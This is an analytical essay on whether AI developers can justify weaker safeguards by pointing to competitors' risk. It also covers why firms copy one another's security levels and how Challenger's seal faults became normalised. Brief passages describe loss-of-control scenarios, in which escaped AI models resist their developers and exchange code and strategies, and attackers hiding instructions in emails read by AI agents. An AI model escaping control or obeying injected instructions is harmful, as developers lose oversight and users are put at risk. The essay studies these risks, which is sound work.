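The company is right that withdrawing would make people less safe. But if it then matches the competitor's lower safety standards, it eliminates the entire benefit that justified staying.

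The distinction is less clear when a safeguard is so demanding that keeping it amounts to withdrawing. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic could not protect its future models against theft by states, on the timescale it expects, without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. His argument is strong for a requirement like that, but much weaker for the misuse filters that Anthropic already runs while remaining one of the leading developers, and which it has promised to maintain.

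### When attackers can go elsewhere

The argument for matching is most plausible for misuse, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for total misuse risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

Matching a less careful competitor leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model. They may not, because information about a model's dangerous abilities is often not public. An attacker may just open the best-known assistant.

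Attackers must also be able to switch easily to the less careful competitor's product. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an ordinary chatbot to a model that the user has to download and run can require suitable hardware and some skill. An attacker may also have a reason to stay with the careful company's product if they already use it for other things.

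Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, the competitor's model helps anyone who asks, and the careful company's model refuses all of them. If all 100 know about the competitor and are willing to switch, the careful company's refusals prevent nothing. If 40 don't know or don't bother, only 60 get help. Dropping the company's safeguards would raise that number to 100, an increase of two-thirds. To justify dropping them, the company would need evidence that almost everyone it refuses would switch to the competitor, which means knowing something about the habits of people who are trying to hide.

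The last condition is that attackers gain nothing from using both models together, and Williams and colleagues consider it unlikely to hold. They cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how attackers can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Imagine an attack with two stages, both of which must succeed:

| Model used | Chance of success at stage one | Chance of success at stage two | Chance of completing the attack |
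|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor's only | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| The careful company's only, without safeguards | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Whichever is better at each stage | 90% | 90% | 81% |

If the careful company removed its safeguards, the attack would be nine times as likely to succeed. But a test that scored each model on the whole attack would rate the two as equally dangerous, so the company might conclude that removing its safeguards would add no risk.

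A company's errors in judging a competitor also tend to favour relaxing its own safeguards. It can overestimate how capable the other model is, perhaps because of an exaggerated press release, or overlook some of the other model's safeguards. Either mistake makes its own safeguards look less useful than they are, and commercial pressure gives it little reason to look for the mistake. Karnofsky himself says that Anthropic finds it very hard to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even the abilities of models they use only internally. He gives this as a reason not to promise a pause that depends on what competitors do, but it is also a reason not to weaken a safeguard because of what they do.

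### Accidents and loss of control

People who are harmed by accident, for example when they ask about a medicine or talk to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, use whatever model is at hand rather than seeking out the most dangerous one. Williams and colleagues therefore expect such harms, including bad health advice and help with suicide, to grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model. In the medicines case, the 30 additional injuries fall on the careful company's own users, who would otherwise have had a safer product.

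Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop it. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is 1.99%, slightly less than double, because the chance that neither model causes a loss of control is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

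More generally, if other developers will cause a catastrophe with probability *q*, and one more developer would cause it with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then the additional developer raises the total by

p × (1 − q)

The new developer adds to total risk only in cases where nobody else has already caused the catastrophe. This hardly matters when *q* is small but matters a great deal when *q* is large, as the table shows for developers who are all equally risky.

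| Risk from each developer | Total with two developers | Total with three developers | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

If two developers each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, a third with the same risk adds nearly 1 percentage point to the total. If each carries an 80% risk, the third adds only 3.2 points, because the first two have already brought the total to 96%. The risk a company adds therefore shrinks as its competitors become less safe, so a company judged by the risk it adds is easiest to excuse when the total risk is highest.

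In the second row, any of the three can claim to be the third and truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 points to the risk the others would create anyway. Those three reports add up to 9.6 points, but the actual risk is 99.2%, so nobody takes responsibility for the other 89.6 points.

Safeguards are undervalued in the same way. Suppose each of the three developers could cut its own risk from 80% to 10%. If only one does, the total falls from 99.2% to 96.4%, which hardly seems worth the expense. If two do, it falls to 83.8%, and if all three do, it falls to 27.1%. The last developer to act lowers the total by almost 57 percentage points, while the first lowers it by less than 3 with the same effort. Anthropic describes this collective action problem and is right that one company cannot solve it alone. But a developer that decides by marginal risk will conclude that its safeguard is nearly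 worthless, even though the total cannot fall much without it.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the total risk could be lower or higher. If all developers rely on the same training method, and the main uncertainty is whether that method is safe, their models may all fail or all be safe. In the extreme case, two developers who each carry a 1% risk create a total risk of 1%, so the second adds none. But Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might worsen one another's behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could raise the total above the figure for independent risks.

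### How a moving baseline hides growth

So far the competitor's model has stayed the same. In practice, developers keep releasing new models, so a baseline set by the latest one changes with each release. Suppose each release may carry up to 5% more risk than the last, and every release uses the full allowance.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
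| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

By the twentieth release the risk is about 2.65 times its starting level (1.05<sup>20</sup>), and every release has passed. If the developer had instead set a fixed limit of 5% above the starting level, the second release would have failed.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, name the two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. They worry that as developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe enough on its own while the combined risks from all models become unacceptable.

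What the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep" is the same problem across an industry. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. This carries some weight as an admission because the Forum's members wrote the policies it was describing. As one remedy, it suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about them for others to do the same. That would stop a company from falling behind the rest, but the commitment would require less of it if the other companies all weakened their safeguards.

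Williams and colleagues distinguish this kind of slow decline, in which no one is responsible for watching total risk, from a sudden one, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. A sudden decline can happen even if every company judges its competitors accurately, because they all now measure themselves against the least responsible one.

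A pre-AI baseline avoids the drift, but adding up increases measured from it can overstate the total risk. Imagine an attack that succeeds 5% of the time without AI, and two equally capable models that each raise this to 20%. With a pre-AI baseline, each developer reports an increase of 15 percentage points. Adding these gives 30, although an attacker with access to both models may still succeed only 20% of the time. With a post-AI baseline, the second developer reports no increase, and so does every later one. The pre-AI figure still shows how much more dangerous the world has become, while a long run of zeros hides it.

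How much a developer seems to add to loss-of-control risk depends almost entirely on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without language models, estimated largely from historical rates and past incidents, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. A world without AI has no risk of an AI system escaping its developers' control, so all of that risk is marginal risk when measured against such a world. A developer can therefore make its share look small only by comparing itself with other developers.

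Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind their estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The first two take little effort. The third requires someone to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and developers can't determine that by comparing themselves with competitors.

### Krueger's objection to marginal risk

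David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, rejects marginal risk as a way of deciding whether to build dangerous AI at all. He asks readers to imagine a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argues that its conduct would not become acceptable if its director learned that another laboratory was equally careless. The second laboratory also adds to the total risk, raising the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic within a year from about 11% to about 21%. Krueger grants that "everyone else does it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but he doubts that many people would accept it from someone who is putting everyone's life at risk.

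He also thinks that marginal risk is too easy to manipulate. A developer can divide a large, dangerous advance into smaller ones and proceed at the same overall speed. Under the 5% rule above, a single release that raised risk by 20% would fail, but four releases of 5% each would pass and raise it by slightly more. A limit on how fast risk may grow would prevent this for one developer, though Krueger knew of nobody who had proposed one. Increases from many developers would still add up. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk grows by about 10%, and at that rate it would more than triple in a year.

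Krueger first argued that since there are only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much. A reader replied with a counterexample, the source of the 80% figures above, in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The overall chance of disaster is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% if there were only two developers. The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

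Krueger accepted the correction and said that his estimate was more accurate when risks are small. This concession means that a company in a very dangerous industry can be right that leaving would change little. The reader still did not think the marginal calculation was a good guide, because it leaves out the possibility of developers coordinating and the greater chance that one will stop cooperating when there are more of them.

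Krueger also concluded from the example that if a single project has such a high chance of killing everyone, its builders have a strong reason not to begin, even if they care only about themselves. Each developer would be willing to hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Karnofsky also denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks some of them want to race and would welcome a competitor's pause.

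Another reader objected that Krueger had the wrong target, because people at companies such as Anthropic defend their work in the belief that it improves the odds of a good outcome, not by saying that it adds little risk. Amodei's essay supports this. Krueger answered that he was criticising the adoption of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals believe. He has a point too, since Anthropic has a formal procedure for what it calls marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

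Much depends on the word "unavoidably". It makes sense to treat other developers' risk as fixed, and ask what one more company adds, only if they will go ahead whatever happens. If an agreement or a law could restrain them, a company that treats their risk as fixed may help to make it so. Some of the people who would have to carry out that restraint think it is possible. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The potential gain may be large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally models three racing companies, and in that model removing the contest between them closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

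### What each side has to show

A company that wants to weaken a safeguard because a competitor's is weaker has to show that the safeguard protects only against misuse, that nearly everyone it stops would get equally useful help elsewhere, and that attackers could not combine the two models. The first two conditions might hold for a filter on a narrow kind of request, if an equally capable model is well known, free and easy to run. Studying the competitor can give the company evidence only of the competitor's carelessness, which is not enough.

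A company that refuses to pause alone has to show that its presence at the front reduces the risk from other developers by more than it adds through its own models and through faster competition. It would count in the company's favour if competitors had adopted its safeguards, especially if governments had not pressured them to. The company would also have to explain why it cannot keep its existing safeguards while it competes.

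Critics of marginal risk can make their case more easily for accidents, where they only need to show that more people use the weakened product. To argue that one company should pause, they have to show that others would follow or that governments would respond. Otherwise they are asking it to give up its position for a reduction in risk like the one from 99.2% to 96.4%.

Anthropic has begun a partial test of these claims. On 30 November 2026, the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still opposes a pause in development, so Anthropic is risking customers more than its research lead. Karnofsky's prediction will look sound if competitors take those customers and change nothing. If they delay their own releases,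 it will be harder for any developer to call the others' risks unavoidable.

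## Why do companies copy one another's level of security?

Companies copy one another's level of security mainly because security is hard to measure and because a company often gains little by being the only careful one. Economists have modeled both problems, and a related model shows why AI developers might cut back on safety when they are racing each other. The people who set security budgets seldom say they follow their peers, but they rely on shared lists, rankings and recommendations that lead many of them to similar choices.

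### When buyers cannot see security

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so people with good cars keep them. That lowers the average value of the cars for sale, and the price falls until mostly bad cars, or "lemons", remain. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applied this kind of economics to computers and argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical shortcomings.

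In this invented example, several suppliers sell AI agents that handle refunds for online shops. A secure agent costs $130 a month to provide and is worth $150 to a shop, while an insecure one costs $90 and is worth $100. The secure agent creates the larger gain, $20 against $10. But if shops can't tell the two apart and half the agents are secure, a shop will pay at most $125, which doesn't cover the cost of a secure one. Suppliers of secure agents leave the market, and the price falls to $100 or less.

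If at least 60% of the agents were secure, shops would pay $130 and the secure suppliers could stay. Even then, any one supplier could drop its security, save $40 a month and still charge the same price.

Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has repeatedly warned that the software market is broken and gives companies too little reason to build secure technology, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. ITPro's *NCSC CTO says what everyone is thinking about software security* reports that he made the same case at the CYBERUK conference.

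The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas security suppliers are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a study by the analyst firm Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies gave their own security controls the same rating for effectiveness, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

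The remedy depends on whether suppliers know how secure their own products are. A supplier that knows its product is secure can offer a warranty or pay for a certificate, but if nobody knows, someone first has to invent a reliable test. AI developers often lack such a test, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4. A customer who can't get a reliable answer even from the developer may have little to judge by except what other customers have bought.

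### When a partner's weakness spreads

A company that can judge its own security perfectly may still copy other companies' level of security if their weaknesses put it at risk. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but still carries unscreened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection.

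The same model can describe two firms with connected computer systems. Let *p* = 10% be the chance that an unprotected firm suffers a direct breach, *q* = 20% the chance that attackers reach it through an unprotected partner, *L* = $10 million the loss from a breach, and *c* the cost of protection. Here *q* can be larger than *p* because attackers may pass through the partner without harming it. In the model, protection stops every direct breach but none that come through the partner, and a second breach adds no further loss.

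If the partner protects itself, only the direct risk remains. Protection is then worth its cost up to

pL = 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million

If the partner does not protect itself, the firm's expected costs are

with protection: c + qL

without protection: pL + (1 − p)qL

The factor (1 − p) avoids counting the loss twice when both breaches happen. Protection is cheaper only if

c < pL + (1 − p)qL − qL = p(1 − q)L = $0.8 million

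The limit is lower because the firm has a 20% chance of suffering the loss through its partner anyway, in which case its own protection would be wasted. If protection costs $0.9 million, which is between the two limits, each firm's expected cost is as follows.

| | The partner protects itself | The partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| The firm protects itself | $0.9 million | $2.9 million |
| The firm does not | $1.0 million | $2.8 million |

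Each firm does best by doing what the other does, so both protect themselves or neither does. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, because neither firm can gain by changing alone. Each firm pays $0.9 million if both protect themselves and $2.8 million if neither does. If neither is protected, a firm that started protecting itself would lose $0.1 million and save the other $1.8 million. A fine or subsidy of slightly over $0.1 million would therefore be enough to make both firms protect themselves.

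However, copying explains the firms' behaviour only within a narrow range of costs.

| Cost of protection | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below $0.8 million | Both protect themselves, whatever the other does |
| $0.8 million to $1 million | Both or neither |
| $1 million to $2.8 million | Neither, although both would gain if both did |
| Above $2.8 million | Neither, and protection would not be worth it even if both paid |

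The third row is a prisoner's dilemma, so one firm improving its security would not persuade the other to do the same. Two firms with the same poor security may therefore be responding to the same costs rather than copying each other.

The range of prices at which either all firms or none may buy protection widens quickly as a network grows. If a firm has *k* unprotected partners, and each can independently pass on a breach with probability *q*, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computer networks puts the most worth paying for protection at p(1 − q)<sup>k</sup>L. This limit falls to about $410,000 with four unprotected partners, $107,000 with ten and $12,000 with twenty. It is still $1 million if all the partners protect themselves, so in a large network nearly any price below $1 million can leave either every firm protected or none.

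An airline's limit hardly changes with the number of other airlines. Under the same figures, it stays between $0.80 million and $0.82 million, because a bomb, unlike a virus that copies itself, can explode only once. Most companies probably fall between these two cases, because a breach at one supplier rarely reaches every customer. Executives do take the risk seriously. *Beyond the firewall* (2026), an interview study from Cambridge Judge Business School, found that risks from suppliers and other third parties were among the top priorities for governance.

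The model's most important assumption is that protection can't stop harm that comes through a partner. Vaccination does protect people from infection by others, so, as Kunreuther and Heal note, you gain more from it when fewer people around you are vaccinated. In the example above, protection that also blocked breaches from the partner would be worth $2.8 million to a company with a careless partner and $1 million to one with a careful partner. El Al had this kind of protection when Kunreuther and Heal were writing, because it was the only airline that screened bags transferred from other airlines. A company that guards against breaches through its partners' systems likewise has less reason to copy their carelessness.

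### Racing AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

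The teams also have some "enmity" *e* towards one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would then face a higher risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

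s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals lower the safety level because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
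| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*. If it chose a higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

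Both effects have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When *µ* and *e* are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities rather than only their own.

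The results also depend on how bad the model assumes a disaster to be. At maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success, so a team that expects to lose has nothing to fear from one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is bad enough, each state does best by pausing, whatever the other does. If it is somewhat less bad, each wants to pause only if the other will. If it is less bad still, both race, especially when they are almost level. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

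In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams also choose only once, so no team can respond when another slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows its rival will notice and follow. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster.

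So it can be dangerous for rivals to know how capable each other's models are, but helpful to know that one of them has stopped. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only partly trust each other, getting this news faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also accounts for the gap between the models companies sell and the stronger ones they keep internal, and finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

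Companies may remain in danger if they agree only on safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a scenario in which racing leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. If every company had to devote a quarter of its computing to safety but could still choose its own pace, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. A common, slower pace would reduce it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison between the policies is more useful than the exact figures.

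A little evidence suggests that people copy a rival's risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-person race. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

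The researchers had not planned those analyses in advance, and the results did not support the hypotheses they had registered. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move, and neither did the players' general attitude to risk. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm people outside the race. The experiment suggests that rivals' behaviour can matter more than the size of the danger, but it is weak evidence about how executives would act.

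### How security chiefs set budgets

The best direct evidence on how companies choose a level of security comes from Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*. They interviewed 40 executives, mostly chief information security officers at large organisations, and asked them to rank their three main ways of deciding which threats to deal with first. Industry best practice came top, followed by formal frameworks such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. Past attacks on the company came third and quantitative measures fourth, though most executives who chose quantitative measures ranked them last of their three. "What peers are doing" came last overall, below gut feeling.

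Taken literally, this means that security chiefs use checklists far more than peer comparison. But "best practice" is largely a written record of what other companies do, and most of those who chose it relied on a simple list such as the SANS Top 20 Critical Controls. The executives also said most often that feedback from peers was the information that helped them most in choosing between products, and nearly all the American executives belonged to a group where they could get it. In addition, 82% used reports from the research firm Gartner, usually to draw up a shortlist. Companies that begin with the same shortlist will often end up with the same products, even if none of them sets out to copy.

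Very few of the executives estimated losses in money. One said he avoided telling the board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years, because he didn't think the argument worked at that level. Another called return on investment in security a fallacy. A retail security chief thought such calculations made sense for customers' personal records but not for encryption. In the interdependent security model, firms know *p*, *q* and *L*. The executives mostly did not claim to know these values, so it is doubtful that they use the model's calculation when they copy their partners.

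While 46% of respondents thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, only 7% said the same of their peers, and 64% said their peers spent too little. The two views can't both be accurate for the group as a whole unless these 40 were unusually careful. If they were right about their peers, a company that matched the average would be spending too little.

Some of the executives resisted copying. When managers at one company asked for biometric logins because "everyone else is doing it", the security chief refused, since he thought the money would do more good against other threats. Another avoided meetings of security chiefs so that their thinking would not limit his own. But comparison can also raise standards. At one government body, an official graded each division on 20 security measures and showed executives the results, and the divisions began competing for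 better grades.

These interviews are more than a decade old, and IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they follow the crowd. In a newer study, *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that the managers increasingly see security as a competitive advantage. If buyers reward security, that would weaken the lemons argument. But the managers reported their own views, not what customers paid, and few of the executives in the 2015 interviews named customers' requirements as a main reason for spending.

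Boards of directors can add to the pressure on companies to compare their security with others'. In *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, most of the experts interviewed said that boards without expertise often ask superficial questions such as "How are we doing?" Some of these boards also depend on the security chief to teach them how to oversee his or her work. The security chief can easily answer "About as well as our competitors", and the directors have little means of checking whether that is good enough. Many smaller companies lack a dedicated security budget, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026), so they may have nobody to ask. Insurers' conditions also steer companies towards the same controls.

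### How companies choose AI products

There is much less evidence on how companies vet the AI products they buy. According to the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, a 2025 market analysis identified 66 providers of AI security services, and a separate 2026 study found 111. The growth suggests more companies are paying for help, but it doesn't show how many buyers test a product before they deploy it, or what would make them reject one.

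Buyers could use a common minimum standard instead of copying each other. The British government has published voluntary codes of practice, one for AI security and one for software security, and a buyer can require its suppliers to follow them. *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls such codes rigorous and practical but finds little evidence that organisations or suppliers intend to adopt them widely enough to make a large difference.

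Outside audits could also make hidden quality easier to see. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no penalties, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that it also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. Audits might therefore help with the lemons problem without slowing the race.

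A buyer can run a trial, as many large companies in the 2015 interviews did with security products. A company that tries out an AI agent will soon learn whether it handles refunds correctly, but is less likely to learn what it will do when a skilled attacker hides instructions in a customer's email. Some companies deploy agents even though they know about such weaknesses.

### Is copying a mistake?

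Copying another company's security makes sense when that company has learned something the copier doesn't know. A security chief who asks five others how a product performed gets information that would take months to collect alone. Copying also protects the person who decides, because a breach is easier to defend if the company took the usual precautions, and a court may treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care.

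Copying other companies works much less well when they were copying too. Suppose a security chief who studies a product has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If eleven security chiefs study it independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If one studies it and the other ten copy the verdict, all eleven will agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time. A buyer who sees only that eleven companies use the product can't tell which happened, and unanimous agreement may look like the stronger evidence.

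Copying a product or a precaution is also easier to justify than copying a level of risk. Other companies can report whether a tool was easy to install and caught the attacks they know about. They usually can't say whether they spent enough overall, and a company with more valuable data or more determined attackers may need to spend much more.

For AI products, the experience of peers is most useful for faults that appear often and quickly, and is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose 20 similar companies have each used an AI agent for a year without a serious breach. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb used earlier for the medicines assistant, a buyer can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 15% a year. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 company-years without a breach, and by then the suppliers would probably have replaced the model many times.

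## How does a known fault come to be treated as normal?

An organisation can come to treat a known fault as normal by letting it pass once, seeing no harm follow, and counting that as evidence of safety the next time. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA and its contractor began with a fixed expectation that hot gas would never damage certain rubber seals, but over about four years they came to judge the damage against what earlier flights had survived. Cost pressure, heavy workloads and changes in perception can also lead an organisation to accept a known fault, but the evidence for them is weaker.

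### The Challenger seals

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was a stack of steel sections. Two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

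| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Did not raise it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage to main rings in two joints | Accepted it, citing a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had passed some main rings, and a backup ring showed heat damage for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
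| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each one |

The safety margin in the 1984 decision was 0.005 inches, or about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the main ring would seal. When a main ring failed to seal in April 1985, it lost nearly twice as much material as the supposed maximum.

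NASA took that failure seriously, but Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who imposed the launch constraint, then waived it six times in a row. He told the Commission that the constraint required him to check whether new damage was "within our experience base". Every damaged flight that returned safely enlarged that base, so the constraint became easier to satisfy as damaged flights accumulated.

A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The shuttle programme had flown 24 missions without a disaster before Challenger was lost on the 25th. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, that record shows only that the risk was probably below about 12% per flight. If the true risk had been 1 in 25, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of getting through all 24 (0.96<sup>24</sup>).

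Managers also had no experience of a launch as cold as Challenger's, when the joint was at about 31°F. The night before, they looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights, which would have revealed one. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged seals, compared with all four at 63°F or below.

### Why the engineers kept approving flights

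The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading documents in the National Archives. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged seals. She also concluded that NASA's managers had followed every rule for deciding on a launch.

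Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. The "deviance" was in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had predicted. The staff who accepted it were following their organisation's procedures. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one, because it set the precedent for the rest. Each later decision seemed small and correct, and nobody involved saw where the decisions were leading.

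The order in which information arrived made it easier to treat the fault as normal. Clean flights often followed damaged ones, so a problem seemed to have gone away. Engineers suspected that cold had contributed to the damage in January 1985, but thought such a cold spell unlikely to recur. By the middle of that year nearly every flight came back with damage, which reassured them because they expected more of it. They had raised the air pressure in a leak test to make sure the rings sat properly, knowing that the test could blow holes in the protective putty and let more gas through. In the joints at the rocket nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as they increased the pressure.

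Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round makes the next seem safer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the next shuttle disaster, objected in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff believed the seals were safe. Their confidence rested largely on the backup ring, which managers kept citing even after NASA formally reclassified the joint in December 1982 because the backup could not be relied on. Vaughan's account explains well why they did not feel they were gambling, but it does less to show that their confidence was justified.

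The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 suggests that the pattern was more than one team's mistake. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights and damaged the heat-resistant tiles. NASA came to treat this as a maintenance problem, until a piece fatally damaged a wing. The board that investigated the accident compared NASA's record of past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. NASA was still careful about some faults. The board found that it had grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faults with an obvious link to the loss of a mission, such as bad wiring.

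The Board's support for Vaughan's theory is not entirely independent, however, since she was asked to join it. Both cases also came to light because they ended in disaster. Many organisations probably accept a recurring fault for years without an accident, and nobody investigates them, so two shuttle losses can't show how often normalised faults turn out to be dangerous.

### Drift under pressure of cost and workload

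The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone reclassifying a fault. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described an organisation as working within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff can't keep up with the work if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary.

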